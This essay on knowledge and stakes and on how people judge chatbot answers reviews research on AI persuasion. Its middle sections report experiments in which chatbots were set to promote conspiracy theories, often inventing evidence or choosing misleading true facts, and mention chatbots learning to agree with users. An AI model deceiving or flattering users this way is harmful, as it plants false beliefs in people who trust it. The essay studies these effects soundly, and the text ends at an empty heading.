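Keith DeRose's bank cases, from 1992, are the usual starting point. On a Friday afternoon, a man and his wife drive to the bank to deposit their pay. The queue is long, and he suggests coming back on Saturday, because the bank was open when he went on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version, little depends on the deposit, and he says he knows the bank will be open. In the other, an important cheque will bounce unless they deposit the money before Monday. When his wife reminds him that banks sometimes change their hours and asks whether he really knows, he admits that he doesn't and goes to check. He has the same evidence in both versions, yet it sounds right for him to say he knows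 in the first and that he doesn't in the second.

DeRose argues that "know" requires more in some conversations than in others, so both statements can be true. Jason Stanley, in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), argues instead that what a person knows depends partly on what is at stake for her. On his view, she knows that the bank will be open when she has little to lose, but doesn't know it on the same evidence when she has a lot to lose.

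Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a similar conclusion in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009), using the principle that if someone knows something, it must be certain enough for her to act on. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the bank will be shut on Saturday, and that queuing today would take £10 worth of her time. If a late deposit would cost her £5, going home would cost her 15p on average, so she should go home. If a late deposit would cost her £5,000, going home would cost her £150 on average, so she should queue. She then can't reasonably act on the belief that the bank will be open, so by the principle she doesn't know that it will be, even if the same evidence would give her knowledge when she had little to lose.

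On the traditional view, stakes affect only what people should do. Its defenders reject the principle, because someone can know a thing and still have good reason to check it. Jessica Brown's example is a surgeon who knows which kidney is diseased but should still check the patient's notes before operating. The traditional view also avoids the odd consequence that someone could come to know the bank's opening hours merely by cancelling the cheque. Fantl and McGrath can reply that it sounds strange to say "I know it's open, but I'd better make sure". Perhaps it does, but people also say "I know I locked the door, but I'll just check".

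Experiments can test part of this dispute, because DeRose and Stanley both rely on what sounds right to ordinary speakers. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and colleagues gave versions of the bank case to people in more than a dozen countries and found no general tendency to deny knowledge when the stakes were higher. Ángel Pinillos had earlier found an effect by asking how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows it has no typos. People gave higher numbers when more depended on the essay. But Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found a similar pattern when they replaced "knows" with "believes", so people may have been judging how carefully the student ought to check.

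These results weaken the argument from ordinary speech. They weaken Fantl and McGrath's argument less, because it depends mainly on the link between knowledge and action. I find the traditional view more plausible, because it explains why people should check when the stakes are high without implying that what they know changes with their plans.

### One dosage answer, read twice

Suppose a woman reading a crime novel wonders whether the victim took a dangerous number of painkillers. She asks a chatbot, which answers that the safe limit is eight tablets a day. The answer is right, and she knows the chatbot is right about such questions 97% of the time. If the answer were wrong, she would only misjudge the plot.

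A week later she has toothache. She has taken six of the same tablets today, wants two more and remembers the answer. If the limit is really lower, she could damage her liver, which she would pay £20,000 to avoid. A 3% chance of that is an expected loss of £600, and reading the leaflet in the box takes only a minute.

Both views imply that she should read the leaflet. On Fantl and McGrath's view, she may have known the limit when she was reading the novel, but she doesn't know it now. On the traditional view, if the chatbot's record was good enough to give her knowledge then, she still knows the limit now, but she should check it before she risks her liver. If she takes the tablets without checking and comes to no harm, a traditional philosopher can say she took a foolish risk on something she knew, while Fantl and McGrath would say she didn't know it.

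She could also ask a pharmacist. He may be no more accurate than the chatbot, but he vouches for his answer and could lose his job over a careless one, so he has a reason to check if he is unsure.

The same disagreement applies to what people learn in low-stakes experiments. A participant might learn an accurate fact about pension fees from a chatbot with a good record. On Fantl and McGrath's view, she could stop knowing it on the day she has to choose a pension, without forgetting anything or hearing any new evidence. On the traditional view, she would still know it, though she would be wise to read the pension's terms carefully before choosing.

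## How well people screen what chatbots tell them

A woman with toothache has good reason to check a chatbot's answer before she takes more tablets, but she may not if nothing makes her doubt it. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that this could happen often. He suggests that chatbots can get past people's vigilance without deceiving them, because they have the qualities people look for in a trustworthy source.

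### Cues that stop working

Maynard starts from the theory of epistemic vigilance. On his reading, people look for reasons to doubt what they hear, and provisionally accept a claim when they find none. A speaker who sounds fluent, seems kind and has nothing to gain gives them little reason to doubt. The evidence is good at least for fluency. Maynard cites Fazio and colleagues, who found that fluent statements seem truer even to people who know facts that contradict them.

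These cues are somewhat informative when they come from people, because they take effort to produce. Magnus made a similar point about writing style, and it also applies to helpfulness. A friend who gives up an evening to help with someone's mortgage paperwork probably cares how it turns out.

A chatbot shows the same qualities whether its claim is true or false. It writes fluently, stays helpful however long the conversation lasts and earns no commission, though the company that runs it may profit. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals". The fluency and helpfulness are real, but they don't indicate what they would in a person. He thinks they are harder to discount than an advertisement's boasts, because everyone knows that boasting is easy and that the advertiser wants to sell something.

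He concludes that vigilance may fail even when nobody is lying, and he describes two habits that could make this worse. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings, which can teach a chatbot to agree with its user. (Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one.) People also ask chatbots whether an argument is good or a source is reliable, and so rely on the chatbot for the checking that vigilance is supposed to do.

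People could become overconfident in a chatbot's claims if they treat its fluency as a sign of accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people sound fluent 80% of the time when they are right and 20% of the time when they are wrong. A listener who starts out thinking a speaker is equally likely to be right or wrong should be 80% confident if the speaker sounds fluent. A chatbot always sounds fluent, so its fluency shouldn't change her confidence. If she knows it is right 90% of the time but interprets its fluency as she would a person's, she will be 97% confident instead of 90%.

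That mistake leads her to expect one wrong answer in 37, when the real figure is one in ten. By the checking rule, a £2 check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile once she could lose more than £25, but she won't think so until she could lose more than £92.50.

Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. People have other ways to judge a claim, such as comparing it with what they already know, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. They may also learn to ignore a chatbot's fluency, as they learned to distrust advertising. Maynard expects vigilance to hold up better when people know the subject well, have seen the chatbot make mistakes, or are thinking carefully about a high-stakes decision.

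He also cites the *Science* study as evidence that AI-written messages persuade better than human-written ones, but that study compared AI systems with each other. The later contest between AI and human debaters and canvassers supports the claim better. But a persuader can win by having better arguments, so winning doesn't show that anyone's vigilance failed. To show that, researchers need to know whether people believed the persuader's false claims as readily as the true ones.

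### Discernment and suspicion

Discernment means accepting accurate claims more readily than inaccurate ones, whereas general suspicion lowers belief in both. Suppose a chatbot makes 80 accurate claims and 20 false ones to each of these readers:

| Reader | Accurate claims accepted | False claims accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 0 points |
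| Rejects everything | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 points |
| Reads with some care | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 50 points |
| The same careful reader after a scare | 40 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 50 points |

The second reader has no false beliefs because the scare made her more suspicious, but she is no better than the first at telling true claims from false ones. Her suspicion prevented 8 false beliefs and 32 true ones, which leaves her better off only if a false belief harms her more than four times as much as a true one helps her. So a warning that makes people believe a chatbot less isn't necessarily an improvement.

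### Whether people notice false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues measured discernment indirectly in their contest between AI and human persuaders. They asked persuadees whether their partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that an automated fact-checker rated inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so the share of inaccurate claims accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how dishonest people thought their partner was.

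Each conversation is one data point in this correlation. If people noticed false claims and blamed the persuader for them, the conversations with the most false claims should have drawn the most accusations. Accuracy varied widely between the models in this experiment, so a lack of variation in accuracy is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

Measurement error may also have weakened the correlation, since the fact-checker makes mistakes and people use rating scales differently. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities were 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.05 would imply a true correlation of just 0.1. For the true correlation to be 0.5, both reliabilities would have to be as low as 0.1.

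So people seldom accused the persuaders who misled them most, though they may still have doubted some of the false claims. Someone might think a statistic was wrong without thinking their partner had lied, or reject two claims out of forty and still rate the whole conversation as honest. To find out which claims people believed, researchers would have to ask about individual claims afterwards.

Inaccurate claims were as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and also with people's sense of having learned a lot. The researchers didn't randomly assign false claims, and a persuader who makes many claims of one kind may well make many of the other, so their effects are hard to separate. But if people had discounted the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have predicted persuasion at least as well as the total number. Across the thirteen groups of persuaders, it did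 worse, accounting for 75% of the variation in average effect, compared with 89% for the total. With so few groups, the gap may be partly due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether the AI's long, fast replies left people too little time to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, because attitudes formed with little thought tend to fade faster. Five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This result doesn't support that explanation, though the comparison is rough because the humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

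These findings fit Maynard's hypothesis but don't test its most distinctive claim, that chatbots get past defences that work against human persuaders. The people being persuaded didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, and the correlation doesn't compare the two. People detect strangers' lies on video only slightly more often than they would by guessing, so they might be just as poor at spotting a debater's invented statistic.

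### Arguing for conspiracy theories

Another way to test for discernment is to have the same chatbot defend a false conclusion in some conversations and attack it in others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to promote or debunk the theory. An automated check rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

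The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their usual safeguards. The researchers allowed the chatbots to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Chatbot | Belief change when promoting | Belief change when debunking | Share of promoting claims rated false |
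|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

(These are changes from before the conversation to after it, because there was no control group. In earlier experiments of this kind, belief hardly changed in the control group.)

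Without the instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in the theories when promoting them about as much as it lowered belief when debunking them. The confidence interval in the first experiment rules out an average advantage of more than about one point for debunking. Grok and Gemini made mostly false claims when they promoted a theory, but people's belief in it still rose by 16 to 21 points.

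People also liked the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot's, and said it gave them more new information. They rated the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, slightly more among people who had talked to the promoting chatbot. The pattern was similar in the second experiment. This supports Maynard's premise that a chatbot can seem trustworthy whether or not its claims are true.

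The participants' own choices may explain some of this. They picked theories they already found partly believable, so the promoting chatbot agreed with them and the debunking one contradicted them. A false claim that fits someone's beliefs passes the content check that Sperber and colleagues describe. The same people might have noticed more if the chatbot had promoted a theory they thought was absurd.

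The people who changed their minds most showed some sign of discernment. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Promotion more often produced small changes. Perhaps a strong case against a theory can persuade someone to abandon it, whereas an invented case for it more often leaves them thinking there might be some truth to it.

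### True claims that mislead

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and made no clear difference to its success at debunking them. Part of the reason is that it didn't try to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points.

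When the chatbot did follow the instruction to promote a theory, it was still about 64% as persuasive as the standard version, though only 6% of its claims were rated false. It presumably chose suggestive facts and left out the context. In the first two experiments, promotion raised belief by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Someone who checked each claim in such a conversation separately would have found little wrong. She would also have had to ask what the chatbot had left out, as in the example of the researcher who reports only the patients who improved.

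A fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly wouldn't promote the theories even without an instruction to be accurate. It tried to in 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and argued against the theory in most of the others. Among people whose belief the chatbot was meant to raise, belief fell by 14.0 points on average. In these experiments, people's final beliefs depended more on how the developer or operator had set up the chatbot than on their own ability to screen its claims.

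The new beliefs weren't hard to reverse. After the promoting chatbot had finished, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started.

This is reassuring about corrections, but it isn't strong evidence of discernment, since people may have believed whichever chatbot they talked to last. The fourth experiment partly tests this. Participants who had talked to a debunking chatbot also had a corrective conversation, and their belief in the theory stayed low. However, the second chatbot was only correcting errors and wasn't instructed to argue for the theory. The corrections also came immediately, from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false, whereas outside an experiment people may never learn that a chatbot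 misled them.

### What people would say in public

People were more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

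Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that may be false, partly because doing so could damage their reputation. If so, this is a small example of people being more vigilant when the stakes are higher. A person may lose nothing by privately believing a false theory but could look foolish to everyone she knows if she posts it.

People can be cautious about looking foolish without being discerning, though. Nearly all the theories in the experiment were both false and disreputable, so someone who cared only about her reputation would have behaved much like someone who cared about the truth. The data fit concern for reputation somewhat better, because debunking had just as large an advantage among people whose private belief hadn't moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Someone who feared embarrassment might also keep quiet about a claim that was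 true but unpopular. The posts were imaginary, so nobody risked anything.

### Knowing that the source is an AI

Telling people they are dealing with an AI doesn't seem to protect them much. Participants in the conspiracy experiments knew this, and their consent form said the information might not be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. AI persuasion doesn't depend on people knowing that the source is a machine either, since Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that dialogues with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought it was human.

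Labelling a message as AI-written sometimes makes people more receptive to it. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes four experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek. Participants read a message that argued against their position on a policy issue, such as a case against vaccination for people who favoured it. The researchers prepared the text and kept it the same for everyone, but told some participants that people had written it and others that an AI had.

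People who thought the message came from an AI were more open to it. They were also more willing to share the opposing arguments and look for more information about them, and they felt less hostile towards the other side. People saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

This is the best evidence for the part of Maynard's argument about apparent disinterest. The text was identical and equally one-sided under either label, so only its supposed source could have made people lower their guard. But the researchers mainly measured how willing people were to listen, not how far they changed their minds. Tormala also points out that the work doesn't address whether the information is accurate. If the AI label increases people's receptiveness to true and false messages equally, it makes them less suspicious without changing their discernment.

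Different labels could therefore have opposite effects. "Written by AI" may make the source seem neutral, while "paid for by the bank" gives people a reason to doubt it, though sponsorship disclosures had surprisingly little effect in the savings and shopping experiments.

Costello and colleagues found that the gap between the effects of promotion and debunking was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation increase in participants' trust in AI. The gap was narrower among people who used AI often, and slightly narrower among people with more education.

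Maynard speculates that sophisticated users might be the most vulnerable, because they rely on chatbots more, are confident that they would notice a problem and are good at justifying what they have come to believe. The results for frequent and educated users suggest the opposite. But the gap combines how far the accurate chatbot and the misleading one moved people, so a narrow gap could mean that someone resisted both equally. These users may be more suspicious of chatbots without being better at telling accurate claims from misleading ones. The conversations were also short, while Maynard is thinking about people who have worked with a chatbot every day for months.

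### Turning to AI instead of people

Another possibility is that people trust AI because they distrust the alternatives. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 imaginary situations, such as wanting revenge on someone or needing to know when the light bulb was invented. The choices were an AI, a voice assistant, a friend their own age, an adult and a priest. Students chose the adult 35% of the time and the AI 28%.

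In the three situations the researchers analysed most closely, students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the AI. The relationship was weak. Given one student who chose the AI and one who didn't, the statistical models could tell which was which only 54% to 63% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also used information about age, income and technology use, so distrust of humans can't have contributed much on its own. A survey also can't establish the causal claim in the paper's title, since people who find AI useful may come to think less of other sources.

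The type of question made more difference. In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 102 students a simpler choice between an AI and a human, again in 30 imaginary situations. The students preferred the AI for factual questions and the human for social ones. The researchers also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to decide. Its estimates suggested that students had almost no preference for either adviser before they considered the question.

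Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas suggest that people are less vigilant about AI on factual questions. They may be right, but participants' choices of whom to ask don't show it. A student who asks a chatbot when the light bulb was invented may have reasonably decided that it is more likely to be right than her aunt. Testing her vigilance would require seeing how she responds to a wrong answer, and participants in these studies received no answers.

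### Questioning answers in everyday use

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from real conversations, together with the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections, one of chats people shared publicly and one of ChatGPT conversations people agreed to contribute. A language model labelled a reply "checking" if it asked for evidence, reasons or confirmation, and "challenging" if it disputed the answer or offered a correction.

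Users responded to a checkable claim or recommendation in 368,644 cases, and they checked or challenged it in 28.7% of them. The rate varied widely among conversations with at least five such cases, exceeding 70% in the top tenth.

The wording of an answer had little to do with whether users questioned it. Users were only slightly more likely to check an answer that expressed uncertainty. Nearly a third of answers appealed to research, reports or experts, while 1.3% contained a web address. The true difference is probably smaller, because the method for spotting such appeals was often wrong and the records may have lost some links. Maynard worries about cues like references to authority without a source, but users questioned these answers slightly more often than others.

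Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly young students in technical subjects, and 67.3% agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. Reported checking was almost unrelated to trust in chatbots, with a correlation of 0.01 (interval −0.15 to 0.17). This is weak evidence against the idea that people stop being vigilant when they trust a chatbot, because the survey measured trust and checking with only one question each, and people may overstate how much they check.

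The 67% and 29% figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show that people overstate how often they check. The 67% is the share of people who said they double-check, while the 29% is the share of replies that people questioned. If 67 out of 100 people each questioned four answers in ten and the other 33 never questioned any, 27% of replies would be questioned, and all 67 could honestly say that they double-check. The survey also asked about information that people act on, whereas many chatbot answers lead to no action.

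The records also miss some checks. A user who looks up an answer elsewhere and finds it is right will probably carry on, and one who finds it is wrong may leave without replying. On the other hand, asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as a check, even though the reply comes from the same source as the original claim.

Both studies found differences by topic. In the survey, 68% of people said they always verify factual content, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. In the records, 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 12% of those seeking information and 5% of those about writing. This makes sense because factual claims can be wrong in a way that creative writing can't, and people can tell that technical advice has failed when their problem persists.

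Neither study measured what people stood to lose. The survey's closest question was about work-related output, which 48% said they always verify. That is a smaller share than for factual content, but the categories overlap because work usually involves facts.

The records also don't show whether the answers users questioned were wrong. A rate of 28.7% could come from people who challenge mostly errors or from people who challenge at random. To tell these apart, researchers could collect questions with different stakes for the user, such as a drug dose for a character in a novel and one for the user, and check which answers were wrong. If users questioned more of the wrong answers about their own doses but no more of the correct ones, higher stakes would have made them more discerning. If questioning rose equally for both, users would only have become more suspicious.

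## Judging AI answers that are hard to verify

Researchers could run that test with drug doses because they can look up the right dose. People also ask chatbots what is causing a rash, whether house prices will fall and whether to forgive a brother. They often have no practical way to check the answers, and for the last question nobody has an established correct answer to compare against.

Verifiability is the chance that a practical check would expose a false claim. Even a hard question can have an answer that is easy to check. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished one in a minute. Verifiability also depends on who is checking, since a tax adviser may instantly see a mistake that her client would never find.

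### Why some claims resist checking

| Why checking is hard | An AI answer of this kind | What a check would take |
|---|---|---|
| It costs too much | "Your lease allows you to sublet" | Paying a solicitor to read 90 pages |
| It needs expertise | "This rash is eczema" | Knowing what similar rashes look like |
| The outcome comes too late | "House prices here will fall within ten years" | Waiting ten years |
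| The evidence is private | "I recommended this fund only because of its fees" | Seeing what actually produced the recommendation |
| No agreed standard exists | "You should forgive your brother" | Agreement on what would make the advice right |

Money solves the first problem and often the second, since the tenant can hire a solicitor and the patient can see a dermatologist. Time solves the third, but usually only after the person has bought the house. Neither money nor time helps much with the last two. If a user asks the chatbot again why it recommended the fund, she will only get another report of the same kind.

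An answer can be hard to check for several reasons at once. Advice to leave a job, for example, depends on a forecast about the next job and on a view about what makes a good working life.

### Services that buyers can't judge

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the economic term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts these with clothes, which buyers can inspect in the shop, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it. Chatbots' answers can resemble any of these. A reader can check an anagram on the spot, and a cook learns whether a recipe works by eating the result, but a patient may never find out whether a diagnosis was correct.

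A good outcome can be weak evidence that the advice was good. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider a car that needs only a small adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs, and the owner can't tell that she has paid for work she didn't need. She would notice if he had done too little, because the car would still break down. Similarly, someone who takes a supplement for a cold on a chatbot's advice will probably recover whether or not the supplement works, and may then trust the chatbot more.

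Some experts seem to exploit this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or someone in a doctor's family. Doctors and their families are harder to mislead about whether they need surgery, though they may also be healthier or less keen on it.

Customers can benefit from the usual remedies without becoming experts. A driver can ask the mechanic to put the old part in the boot, and separating doctors from pharmacies keeps doctors from profiting from the drugs they prescribe. These remedies mainly address dishonesty, so they might help with a supplement company's chatbot, but a chatbot with nothing to sell can still be wrong. Liability also addresses honest errors, because a company that had to pay for wrong answers would have a reason to reduce them.

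### What high stakes change when checking can't help

Suppose again that a chatbot's advice has a 10% chance of being wrong and that following wrong advice would cost someone £5,000. By the checking rule, a check that reveals 80% of errors is worth £400 to her. If it reveals only 0.2% of them, it is worth

0.1 × 0.002 × £5,000 = £1

and she shouldn't spend £2 on it, however careful she is.

If the potential loss were £50,000, the same check would be worth £10, so she should make it. But it would still miss 998 of every 1,000 errors, so her expected loss would fall only from £5,000 to £4,990. High stakes give people a good reason to scrutinise a claim when a useful check exists, but without one, more scrutiny achieves almost nothing.

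The rule assumes that she will follow the advice unless she finds an error, but she could also decline to act. If correct advice would gain her £300 and wrong advice would cost her £5,000, following it is worth 0.9 × £300 − 0.1 × £5,000, an average loss of £230. Following it unchecked would be worthwhile only if correct advice gained her more than about £556. So higher stakes can make people more cautious about acting on a claim even when they can't examine it any better. In the film quiz, for instance, people declined to answer more often when each question showed what they could win or lose.

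Declining has the same drawback as general suspicion, because nine times out of ten she would be turning down good advice. Sometimes declining is also unsafe. A man with chest pain who ignores a chatbot's advice to go to hospital has still made a decision that could be badly wrong.

She could also pay for a better check. A dermatologist who charges £150 and would catch 80% of wrong diagnoses is well worth the fee when a mistake would cost £5,000. The 0.2% figure described only what she could find out for £2. A bigger budget makes the same diagnosis much easier to verify, and higher stakes justify spending more. Waiting a week can also help if the rash will look different by then and the delay does little harm. These options mostly apply to claims that are expensive or slow to check or that need expertise. They don't help with claims about a chatbot's private reasons, because a second opinion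 would only be a guess.

### Choosing between two experts

A second opinion that contradicts the first creates a new difficulty. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe when she can't rely on her own opinion of the subject. He calls much of what they tell her esoteric, meaning that only people with the right training can judge whether it is true.

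He lists five kinds of evidence that she could use instead:

- the arguments that the experts give for their views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with them
- their credentials, and how other experts rate them
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A novice who can't judge two experts' arguments directly can still watch how they debate. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some evidence that the first knows more. He trusts quick, smooth replies much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Both signs are weaker with a chatbot, because it replies quickly to everything and will produce an answer, good or bad, to nearly any objection.

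Credentials are also weaker evidence of competence for a chatbot than for a person. A doctor earns a medical degree by satisfying qualified examiners on part of her field, and a doctor who knows that part usually knows the rest. A chatbot that passes the same exam may fail on a closely related question, as Magnus found with philosophical theses. The closest equivalent to a degree would be an independent test of the same version of the chatbot on the same kind of question.

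Goldman considers an expert's interests one of the easier things for a novice to find out. He cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Someone who uses a chatbot may know which company built it but not what hidden instructions an operator has added. Knowing that nobody had told it to favour a product would rule out only one source of error.

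Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. A novice can assess a record in a subject she doesn't understand because claims that only experts can judge now can become easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Someone who keeps making such predictions correctly must know something, even if the novice can't follow the reasoning.

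This kind of evidence is in some ways easier to get for a chatbot than for a person, because testers can ask the same version thousands of questions with settled answers. It works for legal questions that courts later decide and diagnoses that a biopsy confirms. A good record on one-month forecasts is only a rough guide to ten-year forecasts. Moral advice and a chatbot's reports about its own reasons may never become easy to judge, so they don't build up a track record.

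Goldman doesn't claim that a novice will always have enough evidence to choose. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees with him that laypeople have little hope of settling the issue themselves, because training gives experts a significant edge.

### Asking a second chatbot

A second chatbot is the easiest second opinion to get, so it matters what agreement between experts shows. Goldman warns against judging a claim only by how many experts agree with it. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from the followers, even though they are as reliable as he is.

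He shows with Bayes' rule that a second expert's agreement counts as further evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong. The odds that the first expert is right should be multiplied by

chance that the second agrees if the first is right / chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. The user then asks a second chatbot that is about equally accurate. The table uses invented figures for how much the two chatbots' errors overlap. In the middle row, the second chatbot agrees with 94% of the first one's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

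| How the chatbots' errors are related | Chance the first is right if they agree | Chance the first is right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 50% |
| Partly shared | 93% | 57% |
| Identical | 90% | They never disagree |

Chatbots from different companies probably belong in the middle row, because they learn from much of the same text. If so, their agreement should reassure the user only a little. A user who treats them as independent will put the chance of error at 1% when it is really about 7%.

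Disagreement is more useful. In the middle row, it raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 10% to 43%. The second chatbot would disagree with 40% of the first one's wrong answers and 6% of its right ones. Asking it takes about a minute and improves discernment, though the user still has to work out which chatbot is right.

How the user asks the second chatbot probably matters as well. According to Goldman, a second expert's opinion can be at least partly independent if the expert reaches it by a separate route or critically examines the first expert's reasons. A user who asks the second chatbot the question afresh, or has it open the relevant statute, comes closer to an independent opinion than one who pastes in the first answer and asks whether it looks right. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may simply approve that answer.

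### Doses, plants and physics

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ordinary users judge answers that they may lack the knowledge to assess. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions of the answers were wrong. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg, and the wrong gardening answer recommended watering the plant every day.

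Participants looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so people rated even the wrong answers as more accurate than not. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random right answer would be rated higher than a random wrong one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if people were guessing.

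These ratings show people's first impressions, not the best they could do, since participants had nothing to lose and no reason to look up the dose. Anyone who remembered that acceleration is force divided by mass could easily check the physics answer, because the wrong version multiplied them. But among the people who also saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence, Warren and colleagues found no reliable sign that people told right answers from wrong ones better on one topic than another.

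Those people also rated medical answers lower (3.60) than answers about gardening (3.73) or physics (3.75). They marked down correct and incorrect medical answers by similar amounts, so they seem to have been more suspicious of medical answers in general, rather than better at spotting wrong ones. Some suspicion is reasonable, since doctors in an audit cited by Kubsch judged 5–13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions to be unsafe.

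People seem to want help with these subjects. In a separate survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 42% for role-playing and games. When asked why they double-check answers, 39% chose high stakes as one of their reasons. These self-reports don't show how well anyone judges a chatbot's legal advice.

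### Confidence labels

The simplest aid is to show people how confident the chatbot is. Warren and colleagues tested this by randomly adding signs of high or low confidence to some of the screenshots. The signs included a written label, a percentage (85% or 30%) and wording such as a remark that plant experts agree.

Signs of high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, about as much as being right did. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so the signs made people believe the chatbot more without helping them tell which answers were right.

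This isn't a fair test of what a well-made label could do, because the researchers assigned confidence at random and the labels therefore carried no information. A label improves discernment only if it appears more often on right answers than on wrong ones. If high confidence adds 0.15 to a rating, the gap between right and wrong answers grows by

0.15 × (share of right answers labelled "high" − share of wrong answers labelled "high")

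Perfect labels would add 0.15 to the gap, doubling it. If an overconfident chatbot labelled 95% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones "high", the gap would grow by only 0.03, and people would trust most of its answers more. People might also learn to rely more on labels that kept proving accurate, but the study couldn't test this because each participant saw just one answer.

Users don't agree on what confidence labels mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Reading a label this way could stop her from checking an answer she would otherwise have checked.

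After the first ratings, the researchers told participants whether the answer was correct. Trust in the chatbot then rose by about half a point if the answer was right and fell by 1.4 points if it was wrong, and confident mistakes were especially damaging. If users find out about mistakes, this should discourage developers from making chatbots sound too sure of themselves. But with a credence good the customer may never find out, so a chatbot that gives confident wrong diagnoses might keep her trust for years.

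### Sources and highlighted doubts

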